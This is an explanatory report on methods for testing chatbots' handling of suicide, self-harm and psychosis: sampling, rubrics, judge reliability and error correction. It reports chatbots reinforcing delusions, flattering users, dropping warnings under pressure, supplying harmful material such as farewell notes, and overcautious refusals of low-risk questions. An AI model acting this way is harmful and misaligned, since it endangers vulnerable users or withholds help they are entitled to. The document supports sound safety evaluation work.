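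At first, the Kenyan chatbot kept its warning in only 2 of the 9 scenarios in which the user played down the symptoms. After the team changed its instructions and the surrounding software, it kept the warning in all 9. In one conversation, it repeated the warning through six different attempts to play down the same symptom. A test with only one attempt can't distinguish this chatbot from one that drops its warning at the third attempt.

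Mittal and colleagues describe these messages as containing no new medical information, although the pregnant woman did report some movement. Her report didn't make it safe to wait, but other new facts might justify a less urgent reply, such as a suicidal user writing that his sister has arrived and is taking him to hospital. The criteria need to specify in advance which facts would justify such a change. Otherwise, a chatbot that repeats the same warning whatever the user writes would get the best score.

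The size of the improvement is uncertain. The team changed the chatbots in response to failures and added new scenarios between rounds, so the rounds aren't directly comparable. In the first three Kenyan rounds, the chatbot also remembered earlier scenarios, and it once addressed a farmer as the new mother from the previous conversation. The lead author works for UserTrace, the company behind the testing method, which has an interest in showing that it works.

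Some failures came from the software around the model. The Kenyan system could end a session when the user wrote "thanks", even if a safety concern was still open. In another case, the software referred a concern to a clinician and then sent the simulated user back to the main menu. Her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, went to the menu instead of the chatbot or a person. A test that stopped at the first correct warning or referral would have counted both conversations as successes, so the simulated user needs to keep writing for at least a few turns afterwards.

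## Choosing which users and situations to test

A failure rate describes some set of people or conversations, even if the tester never specified which. The *target population* is the set the tester wants the result to describe. It might be all adults in Britain who mention suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in English during one week, or all teenagers who use a particular companion app. The tester also has to choose a unit, such as users or sessions. A man who opens a new chat about suicide 30 nights in a row counts once in a population of users and 30 times in a population of sessions, so heavy users have more influence on a per-session rate.

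Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers should define the population before they choose prompts, because a failure rate is an estimate about that population. They examined a published set of prompts meant to make chatbots break AI companies' usage policies. They found that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and wouldn't in two. A chatbot that answered all ten would be marked as failing every time, though only one answer would clearly break the policy. Suicide tests can have the same problem, since a direct answer is sometimes the right one.

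### How common sensitive conversations are

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

About 1,500 of every million people who use ChatGPT in a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 700 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong to more than one group. For suicide, the share-of-users column covers only explicit signs, while the share-of-messages column also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

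OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Rare conditions are hard to count because even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false cases than real ones. If 1,500 of a million users are at risk, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 4,990 wrongly. The tester would then estimate that 0.63% of users are at risk, more than four times the true 0.15%. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people who hint at their intentions.

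### Even grids, representative samples and hard cases

A tester can cover every combination of user and situation evenly. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* did this with six simulated users aged 13 to 68, each at two stages: having suicidal thoughts but no plan, and having a plan. The researchers kept ten conversations for each combination of user, stage and product. With eight product configurations, that made 960 conversations of 20 turns. Because every product faced the same mixture of users, testers can easily compare products, and they can also see whether one does badly with a particular kind of user. But a 68-year-old widow accounts for a sixth of the conversations, however common such users really are, so an average over all the conversations doesn't describe any real population of users.

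A representative sample instead includes situations about as often as they occur in real use. Williams and colleagues, for example, drew user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations. This kind of sample is good for estimating overall rates but poor for studying crises, because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a random sample of 10,000 would include about five. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

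A sample of real use represents only the users and the period it came from. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. They found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

The remaining option is to pick cases because models fail on them. OpenAI built its October 2025 tests this way so that its models would not score perfectly and it could still measure progress. It warns that the "error rates are not representative of average production traffic".

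OpenAI also estimated how much its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced undesired replies in real traffic, which gives a rough check on the hard tests:

| Subject | Undesired replies in the hard test | Reduction in the hard test | Reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

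All three improvements on the hard tests also appeared in real use, but two of them were smaller there. OpenAI gave no starting failure rates for real traffic, so neither column of reductions shows how often ChatGPT still fails.

Hard cases can be a poor guide even to whether a new model will misbehave more or less often than the last. Williams and colleagues compared their random sample with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the random sample correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases. The hard prompts did so in 54%, little better than chance, probably because old failures show whether a new model still makes the same mistakes but reveal little about new ones.

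*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the sets did not represent ordinary traffic. It argues that a clean result on such a set shows nothing about real use unless the tester can justify an assumption linking the two. It also notes that the prompts could differ from ordinary traffic and still resemble real attacks. Test messages about a crisis should likewise differ from ordinary traffic, so it would be more useful to compare them with messages from real people in crisis, which few outside researchers have.

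How the tester chooses scenarios therefore limits which questions the test can answer:

| Scenarios | Can the chatbot fail? | How often does it fail? | Which chatbot fails more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even grid | Yes, if the grid includes a weak spot | Only on the grid, unless the tester reweights the results | Yes, for each kind of user in the grid |
| Representative sample | Yes, but it will miss rare failures | Yes, for the users and period sampled | Yes, if it contains enough sensitive conversations |
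| Hard cases | Yes, with the fewest conversations | No | Only on those cases, and only if the choice didn't favour one chatbot |

### Weighting common and rare situations

A tester who knows roughly how common each situation is can turn the results of a grid into an estimate for real use. In this invented example, the tester runs 200 conversations in each of three situations with each of two chatbots:

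| Situation | Share of real sensitive conversations | Alder's failure rate | Birch's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing dependence on the chatbot | 80% | 2% | 6% |
| Suicidal thoughts without a plan | 18% | 5% | 8% |
| Suicidal planning | 2% | 40% | 5% |
| **Average with equal weights** | | 15.7% | 6.3% |
| **Average weighted by share** | | 3.3% | 6.3% |

Alder's weighted average is 3.3% (80% of 2%, plus 18% of 5%, plus 2% of 40%). Alder looks about twice as good as Birch with these realistic weights, but more than twice as bad with equal weights.

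The weighted figure is the right one for predicting how many sensitive conversations will go wrong. But in 10,000 such conversations, Alder would fail 80 times with users planning suicide and Birch only 10 times. The 3.3% doesn't show this difference, so the tester should report the result for suicidal planning separately.

The tester could instead include severity in the average. If each failure with someone planning suicide counts as three failures, Alder still scores better, but if it counts as ten, Birch does. Choosing between three and ten is a moral judgement that readers can't see in a single score. The share of each kind of conversation is also uncertain. If suicidal planning made up 10% of sensitive conversations instead of 2%, and dependence correspondingly less, the two chatbots' weighted averages would be almost equal.

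Running 200 conversations per situation also gives a much better estimate for suicidal planning, which would appear in only about 12 of 600 randomly sampled sensitive conversations. Taking more cases from rare groups and correcting for this afterwards is called *stratified sampling*, which Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures. With real transcripts, the tester has to sort conversations into groups before sampling. If the sorting software misses a veiled mention of suicide, that conversation ends up in the wrong group.

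### Published tests and 20,000 real conversations

Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot, has undergone both published tests and an audit of real use. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) reran four published test sets on Ash and several GPT-5 models. Two of the sets were too easy to show differences between the models, because nearly all the replies were safe.

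Ash and GPT-5.2 did differ on a set of 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, each of which the researchers sent 100 times. On suicide and self-harm, 0.4% of Ash's replies were harmful, compared with 29% of GPT-5.2's. The rates were 8.4% and 54% on eating disorders, and 9.9% and 45% on drugs. When the user followed up with an innocent-sounding reason for asking, Ash's rate for suicide and self-harm rose to 10%.

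The remaining set had 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had graded by risk. Ash answered directly 11% of the time and GPT-5.2 60%. Ash never answered the high-risk questions directly, but it gave direct answers to the lowest-risk ones, such as questions about national suicide statistics, only 5% of the time, compared with 18% for medium-risk questions. Part of Ash's low overall rate probably reflects excessive caution, so Stamatis and colleagues' view that Ash adjusts better to the level of risk is debatable.

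The researchers then took 20,000 random conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share their data. A judge read each conversation four times, looking for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In everyday use, Ash also has a separate classifier that monitors the user's messages and can show a banner with crisis resources. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, two psychologists read it:

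| Step | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts. Stamatis and colleagues report that these failures made up 0.015% of all conversations and 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged, and note that failure rates were far higher in the published tests.

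But the tests and the audit measured different things, because every test prompt was about a dangerous subject, while most of the 20,000 conversations in the audit had nothing to do with suicide or self-harm. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800 flagged conversations. Without those, the failure rate is at least 0.56%. Ash's model failed to provide crisis resources in 3 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed (almost 4%).

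The tests and the audit also defined failure differently. The 30-prompt test counted replies with harmful content, and the audit counted replies that lacked crisis resources. A reply that gave dangerous information along with a hotline number would fail the test and pass the audit. Many test prompts also asked outright for harmful information, which most Ash users probably never do.

Finally, the tests ran Ash's model without the classifier, while the audit measured the whole product. The classifier caught more than half of the conversations that the judge flagged. So the gap between the two results doesn't show that published tests exaggerate the danger.

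The audit may have missed failures, so Stamatis and colleagues call their rate a lower bound. Nobody read the 19,200 conversations that the judge didn't flag. If only one in a thousand of them contained a risk that Ash had also missed, there would be about 19 failures in addition to the three found. This could easily happen, because the judge, the classifier and the model may all miss a vague or coded remark. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, although Ash's model interpreted them correctly.

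The December result also doesn't show that Ash had improved, because the researchers had raised the threshold for a flag. Conversations with only one or two positive readings no longer reached the psychologists, and these are probably the ambiguous ones where a failure is most likely. One of the three September failures was a conversation of this kind, in which the user's only reference to self-harm was an abbreviation in the last message.

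The psychologists didn't read the conversations the classifier caught. The audit counted the banner as a success, whatever Ash wrote next to it. The audit also left out psychosis and mania, and didn't measure how often Ash raised a false alarm.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check them. The company had an interest in the choices that shaped the counts, including the definition of failure, though this doesn't make the counts wrong. The authors call the three failures edge cases, with some justification. In one, Ash got the user to commit to contacting another person but gave no hotline number. In another, the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had passed after talking to Ash.

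### Many messages from few people

Stamatis and colleagues sampled conversations, so one frequent user could appear several times. This matters because messages from the same person tend to resemble each other. Suppose a tester collects 100 messages from each of ten people. The chatbot fails on half of one man's messages and on nobody else's, which gives a failure rate of 5%. If the tester had recruited two people like him, the rate would have been 10%, and with none it would have been zero. Collecting another 1,000 messages from the same ten people would not reduce this uncertainty.

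The 12,591 turns in *DelusionEval* come from only 18 people. One person contributed 3 excerpts and another 99. The 28 excerpts used to test whether chatbots help with violence come from just four people.

Moore and colleagues checked how much their results depended on any single person. They repeated each of 17 comparisons between models 18 times, leaving out a different person each time. In each comparison, the same model did better every time. For example, GPT-4o's rate of delusional behaviour was 34.7 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's, and the gap stayed between 33.3 and 36.1 points whoever they left out.

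Some of the smaller differences depended more on which people were included. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped with violence or self-harm 3.3 points more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but the gap fell to 1.6 points without one person's conversations.

Leaving people out one at a time can't show whether the 18 people resemble other users, because all 18 could differ from those users in the same way. The chat logs came from an earlier study in which Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and were willing to upload their conversations. Some came through a support organisation or journalists. People who don't recognise their delusions, or who are too ill to fill in a survey, are probably missing.

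Simulated users have the same limitation. Another thousand runs of the widow's scenario would add nothing about other widows.

### Age, language, disclosure and account history

The worst results in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* were in conversations with an older user, although tests of age often concentrate on teenagers. The judge counted instances of nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief or discouraging contact with other people. When users were planning suicide, companion apps averaged 29.2 instances per conversation with the 68-year-old widow, 16.0 with a 13-year-old girl and 8.9 with a 26-year-old woman.

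These figures don't isolate the effect of age, because each character also has a different history and way of speaking. The apps may have responded to the widow's grief more than to her age. To measure the effect of age, a tester should change only the character's age. The tester should also record whether the chatbot learns the age from the account or only from what the user writes.

*Language* is often missing from tests. Moore and colleagues' earlier study used 19 chat logs and excluded another eight because they weren't in English. The six companion-app characters reflect Singapore's mixture of languages, including Singlish, a local form of English. This makes them more realistic for Singapore, but the study has no matching characters who speak differently, so it can't show whether Singlish changed the replies. To test this, local clinicians could write the same scenario in each language.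 A literal translation might lose the indirect expressions that people use for suicide, and a hotline number may not work in another country.

*Disclosure style* is how openly users describe their situation. The companion-app study varied this together with severity, since users with a plan were also more explicit. The researchers measured the share of conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour. For GPT-5.5, this share was 23% when users had suicidal thoughts without a plan and 10% when they had one. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at roughly 8% to 12%, while Grok 4.3 rose from 65% to 100%. A test limited to explicit planning would have found GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 about equally safe and missed GPT-5.5's weakness with less explicit users. The researchers caution that the judge may react differently to explicit messages, so some of these changes may not come from the chatbots.

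*Account history* can determine whether a reply is a failure. One of the three Ash users who received no crisis resources had received them in a session seven days earlier and got them again three days later. The middle session looks like a failure when read alone, but given the history, it may have been reasonable not to repeat the same crisis number. Tests on new accounts don't cover such users, which is another reason to run some scenarios over several sessions.

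### Companion apps

Companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika offer a simulated friend, partner or other character, and a test limited to general-purpose chatbots can miss how differently they behave. In the same grid of 960 conversations, the share with at least five instances of harmful behaviour was:

| Product | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
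| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

When users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps referred them to crisis help in 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. But Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, did worse on this measure than Replika, a companion app, so the type of product isn't a reliable guide to safety.

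The differences are too large for chance to explain, but the percentages don't show how often real users get harmful replies. The researchers based the characters partly on a study of people who had died by suicide, and most Replika users are presumably in much less danger. The grid also tests every product with the same six users, which is right for comparing the products but ignores that they attract different people.

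Character.AI hosts tens of millions of characters made by its users, and the researchers deliberately picked three very different ones, so their average is a poor estimate of how the typical character behaves. Those three also make up three quarters of the companion-app results, but giving Character.AI and Replika equal weight would lower the companion-app average only from about 15 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation to about 14.

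The researchers drew the ten conversations for each combination only from those that had reached the end, a less visible choice that could matter more. If a product's filter permanently stopped some conversations because they had become dangerous, the sample would have excluded them and made the product look less safe than it was. A tester can avoid this by drawing the sample before the conversations start and counting every conversation in it, including those that the product cuts off.

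## Scoring the conversations

A *rubric* is the written set of criteria that a judge or clinician applies to a transcript. Its author must decide how much of the conversation to score at once, which scores are possible and which of them count as failures. Each decision can change the failure rate for the same transcripts.

### One reply or the whole conversation

Scoring whole conversations instead of single replies raises the failure rate for things a chatbot must never do and lowers it for things it only has to do once. Suppose a chatbot gives a suicidal user ten replies, with a crisis line in the third and harmful advice in the seventh. Scored by reply, it gives harmful advice 10% of the time and omits the crisis line 90% of the time. Scored as one conversation, its failure rate is 100% for harmful advice and 0% for omitting the crisis line.

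Scoring replies separately can also miss harm that comes from repetition. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reply can be safe on its own but harmful if the chatbot keeps giving it without addressing the user's risk. A score for the whole conversation can account for this, but a developer can't tell from it which reply to fix.

Weilnhammer and colleagues had judges score both the individual turns and the conversation as a whole. The average of a conversation's turn scores correlated with its overall score at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation, which leaves about a quarter of the variation in overall scores unexplained. One possible reason is that a single terrible reply among nine good ones barely changes the average but can dominate a reader's impression of the whole conversation.

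### Where a failure begins

VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Spring Health, an American mental health company, built it and published the code. The rubric has five dimensions, and each gets one of four ratings: best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The most serious problem in a dimension determines that dimension's rating.

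In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians apply this rubric to 90 simulated conversations. Clinicians also wrote the ten user profiles, which covered different levels of suicide risk and of openness about it. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each took part in 30 conversations of at most 20 turns. For each chatbot, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 each played all ten users. This corrected a flaw in the project's early experiments, where the model playing the users differed between chatbots.

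Six clinicians employed by Spring Health did the rating. Three of them (one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists) read each conversation without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. That produced 1,350 ratings, 270 for each dimension:

| Dimension | Examples of high potential for harm | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Misses a sign of suicide risk | 1.5% |
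| Confirms risk | Never asks about suicidal thoughts or safety | 53.7% |
| Guides to human care | Gives no valid crisis line | 49.6% |
| Supportive conversation | Blames the user | 0.7% |
| Follows AI boundaries | Diagnoses the user | 13.7% |

The chatbots almost always noticed the risk, but often didn't ask about it or properly guide the user to help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes a similar pattern in newer research.

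Across all five dimensions, 23.9% of the clinicians' ratings were "high potential for harm" and another 33.6% were "suboptimal". A tester who counts only the first group as failures gets a failure rate of 23.9%, while one who requires best practice counts both groups and gets 57.5%. Excluding "not relevant" ratings raises these rates to 27.1% and 65.2%. If a conversation fails whenever any dimension is rated "high potential for harm", the failure rate is at least 53.7%, because 53.7% of readings received that rating for confirming risk alone.

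In 144 of the 322 ratings of high potential for harm, the chatbot was rated this way because it hadn't established whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. If the rubric had called this suboptimal, the share of ratings in the high-potential-for-harm category would have been 13.2% instead of 23.9%. There is a good case for the strict rating, since a chatbot that doesn't ask can't assess how urgent the danger is. But readers may take "high potential for harm" to mean something worse than failing to ask about the user's safety.

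The strict cut-off, which counts only high potential for harm, also misses excessive caution, because VERA-MH rates needless alarm and unnecessary safety questions as suboptimal at worst. Anthropic asks testers to count excessive refusals as failures too in its guidance on wellbeing evaluations.

A finer scale avoids the need to choose a cut-off, but averaging the scores loses information. On SIM-VAIL's scale from 1 to 10, a chatbot could average about 3 because all its replies score 3, or because 78% score 1 and 22% score 10. Publishing the full distribution lets readers apply their own cut-off.

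### How well the judge matched the clinicians

Each conversation had three raters, so Bentley and colleagues could compare 1,350 pairs of ratings. The two clinicians disagreed in 229 of these pairs, or 16.96%. Some agreement happens by luck, however. If the clinicians had assigned their ratings at random, using each one as often as they really did, they would have disagreed about 72.2% of the time. A statistic called *Krippendorff's alpha* compares the two figures:

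1 − 16.96 / 72.2 = 0.77

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly accept 0.70 or more as reliable.

The most common disagreement, in 63 of the 229 cases, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The rubric makes this likely because a different answer to one question can move a rating from the best category to the worst.

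Bentley and colleagues then gave the same rating form to four models. GPT-4o's ratings had an alpha of 0.81 with the majority view of the three clinicians, and the other three models had alphas between 0.77 and 0.82. These figures don't show that the models assessed suicide risk better than the clinicians did, because a majority of three is steadier than any one clinician and so easier to agree with. When Bentley and colleagues counted GPT-4o as a fourth rater instead, the alpha for the whole group was 0.76, so it agreed with the clinicians about as well as another clinician would have.

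The judges were less good at finding the most serious problems. The clinicians' majority gave 106 ratings of high potential for harm, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 82 and GPT-5.2 caught 90. The other two judges' counts were within that range. A judge can therefore have a high alpha and still miss 15% to 23% of the most serious failures.

Raters can also reach similar totals for different reasons. The clinicians objected to the chatbot diagnosing the user in 10% of their ratings on AI boundaries, but this objection appeared in only 1.1% of GPT-4o's. A developer relying on GPT-4o's ratings might miss this problem.

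GPT-4o also agreed with the clinicians much better about some chatbots than others, with an alpha of 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The other judges showed a similar pattern, and the clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o, though GPT-4o's preference for its own style could still have played a part. Practice ratings had suggested that longer, more complicated replies are harder to rate consistently. Whatever the cause, a judge that makes more mistakes about one chatbot than another can distort a comparison between them.

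Each judge gave nearly the same ratings when rerun on the same conversation, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98 over five runs. Running one judge five times therefore mostly repeats its mistakes. Bentley and colleagues recommend combining different models.

The simulated users were a weaker part of the test. Clinicians' impressions of a user's suicide risk matched the instructions in 71.6% of ratings, but their impressions of the user's openness matched in only 36.5%. Users seemed too open about as often as they seemed too guarded, so the mismatches probably didn't bias the average score much, but a separate result for guarded users would be hard to trust.

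Spring Health wrote the rubric, employed all six raters and analysed the results. The raters had trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree with each other less. Outsiders can check the work because Spring Health published the transcripts and the clinicians' ratings.

### The current version of VERA-MH

Belli and colleagues have since expanded VERA-MH from ten users to 100. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and ten at none. The recommended test has two conversations of up to 30 turns with each user.

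The judge now answers up to 35 questions one at a time, most of them with yes or no. The questions in each dimension start with the most serious problem, and the judge moves on to the next dimension as soon as it finds a problem. In early versions, the judge received the whole rubric at once and returned ratings that nobody could trace to a reason. The new procedure identifies the question the chatbot failed. But because the judge stops at the first problem it finds in a dimension, a chatbot with one serious problem there gets the same rating as a chatbot with five.

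Belli and colleagues used this version to test Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, along with other models from the same companies. For each model, they publish a grid of five dimensions by four ratings instead of an overall score. They acknowledge that 20 numbers make models harder to compare, but prefer this to losing information in a single score. A full test costs about $220 per chatbot at May 2026 prices, so cost shouldn't stop outsiders from repeating it.

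The percentages in the grid leave out conversations the judge marked as not relevant, because users without suicidal thoughts would otherwise dilute the failure rate. However, this can mean that chatbots are scored on different sets of conversations. For example, guidance to human care may become irrelevant when a user denies having suicidal thoughts, so a chatbot whose users deny them more often has fewer conversations in which it can fail on that dimension. The agreement figures come from the earlier version, so agreement with clinicians needs to be checked separately for the longer conversations and new users.

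### What a judge should match when clinicians disagree

The clinicians who checked SIM-VAIL, the test with 30 user profiles and adaptive pressure, agreed with each other far less. Weilnhammer and colleagues collected 488 ratings of single exchanges from 27 clinicians. Two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41, while the judge's ratings correlated with a clinician's at 0.49. These figures support Weilnhammer and colleagues' conclusion that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician, but the clinicians' limited agreement with each other makes that a low standard.

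If two clinicians' scores correlate at 0.41, even a judge that captured their shared opinion perfectly would correlate with any one clinician at only about 0.64, the square root of 0.41. Dividing the judge's observed correlation of 0.49 by 0.64 suggests that its correlation with the shared opinion was about 0.77. This assumes that the clinicians' individual errors are unrelated to each other and to the judge's.

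Two judge models from different companies correlated at 0.91 on a combined risk score for whole conversations. SIM-VAIL's results therefore depend little on which of the two is used, but both could be wrong in the same way, since language models learn from much of the same text. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist who helped design the test, also gave whole-conversation scores to a third of the conversations and agreed well with the judge model (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Because the comparison of chatbots uses whole-conversation scores, this is the most relevant human check on it, but it rests on one person's judgement.

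OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when scoring ChatGPT's replies. Such a figure is hard to interpret without a correction for chance. If two experts each mark half of all replies as failures, they will agree on 50% by chance, so 74% agreement is a moderate improvement. If they each mark only 10% as failures, they will agree on 82% by chance, so 74% agreement would be worse than chance.

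A majority vote is sensible when clinicians disagree because one of them overlooked a sentence. It works less well when they have different views of good care, for example on whether a chatbot should repeat a crisis line that the user has already turned down. Suppose 60% of clinicians would call a particular reply a failure. A panel of three will then call it a failure 65% of the time, so the correct answer depends partly on who is on the panel. No judge could match the panels on more than 65% of such replies, on average.

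It would help to report the judge's accuracy separately for cases where the clinicians were unanimous and cases where they were divided. In the VERA-MH study, the three clinicians were unanimous on 336 of 450 items. A judge's rating that differs from a unanimous one is probably a mistake, but a rating that matches the minority view may be defensible.

A tester can also restrict the rubric to criteria that clinicians agree on. For *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation of the Adolescent Mental Health AI Response Tool* (2026), clinicians reviewed possible criteria, and the researchers kept those with good agreement and clear clinical relevance. Three models together then checked chatbots' replies for content that clinical guidelines recommend. Using agreed criteria makes the scores more reliable, but a checklist of recommended content can't detect everything harmful in a reply.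 It also leaves out the criteria that clinicians disagree on, which may include some of the most important ones.

### Help and harm in the same reply

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a mental health evaluation with more than 50,000 simulated conversations. It covers 157 simulated users and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Judges separately scored 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis. The other half are more exploratory, such as helping with creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide.

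Recent models did much better than older ones on several of these behaviours. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. But they still took on practical tasks with worrying purposes, including writing some farewell notes.

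The news site Axios, in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, reports that Transluce increasingly found help and harm in the same reply. A chatbot might urge the user to seek support and then supply the harmful material anyway. Older systems were more likely to supply it without any expression of concern. In this invented example, a tester scores 100 replies from two versions of Alder:

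| Content of the reply | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Support only | 40 | 60 |
| Support and harmful material | 5 | 20 |
| Harmful material only | 25 | 5 |
| Neither | 30 | 15 |

The share of replies that offer support rises from 45% to 80%, but the share with harmful material falls only from 30% to 25%. A test for crisis line offers would show the first change, and a test for harmful material would show the second. Neither would show that harmful material now usually comes with an offer of support, which is some improvement but doesn't remove the material.

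Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in consumer apps than through the API. A rubric that gives credit for the banner alone, like the one used in the audit of Ash, would make the apps look safer than their replies are.

Adding up points can reward a harmful reply. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test that more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists helped build. It covers everyday problems as well as emergencies. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, two experts wrote separate criteria for each of the test's 1,215 conversations, and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Such specific criteria can capture what a user needs far better than a general rubric. But a reply that earned 8 points for empathy and 7 for giving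 a crisis line, then lost 10 for harmful information, would total 5 and beat a brief, harmless reply that earned 4. A tester can prevent this by making certain harms an automatic failure.

Diario TI notes that OpenAI built the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and published the results. The experts' involvement makes the criteria more credible, but the scoring is still not independent.

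Averages across different behaviours can mislead in a similar way. *DelusionEval*, by Moore and colleagues, reports rates for five kinds of flattering or agreeable behaviour. The average is 20.8% for GPT-5.4 and 20.0% for Qwen3.5-397B at low reasoning effort, which makes the two models look alike. But Qwen gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 24.5% of replies, compared with 6.7% for GPT-5.4. The averages are close mainly because GPT-5.4 summarised what the user had written in 30.0% of replies, compared with 10.2% for Qwen. Summarising can reinforce a delusion, but it is also an ordinary part of a supportive conversation, so few clinicians would consider the two behaviours equally serious.

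An average score across subjects can hide poor handling of the rare ones. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined 332 mental health conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's general medical test. Postpartum depression made up 26.8% of them, suicidal crisis 4.5% (about 15 conversations) and psychosis 0.9% (three conversations). A chatbot could handle every conversation about suicidal crisis and psychosis badly and still get a good average.

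### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge makes two kinds of mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable conversations that it leaves unflagged. Suppose 1% of Alder's conversations are failures, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In 10,000 conversations:

| | Conversations | Flagged by the judge |
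|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 |
| Acceptable conversations | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

The judge flags 5.85% of conversations as failures, almost six times the true rate, and only 90 of its 585 flags (15%) are correct. Most are false alarms because conversations without a failure far outnumber those with one, as also happens with detectors that search ordinary traffic for people at risk.

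They also hide differences between chatbots. If Birch fails in 2% of conversations, the judge reports 6.7%. Birch is then twice as likely to fail as Alder, but its reported rate is only 15% higher.

A tester who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can undo the error. The observed rate consists of the real failures that the judge catches and the acceptable conversations that it flags by mistake:

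observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Alder, that is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, for imperfect medical tests. It corrects the overall rate but doesn't show which 90 of the 585 flags are real.

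In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o rated 98 of 450 cases as having high potential for harm, while the clinicians' majority vote gave 106 cases that rating. Every judge caught between 82 and 90 of those 106, so between 8 and 16 of GPT-4o's 98 must have been false alarms. Its specificity, the share of the other 344 cases it correctly left unflagged, was therefore between 95% and 98%. Its overall rate of 21.8% was close to the clinicians' 23.6% because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. A judge that gets the total right on a hard test like this can still be far off on ordinary conversations, where harm is rarer. If the true rate were 1%, GPT-4o would report between 3% and 5% with the same accuracy.

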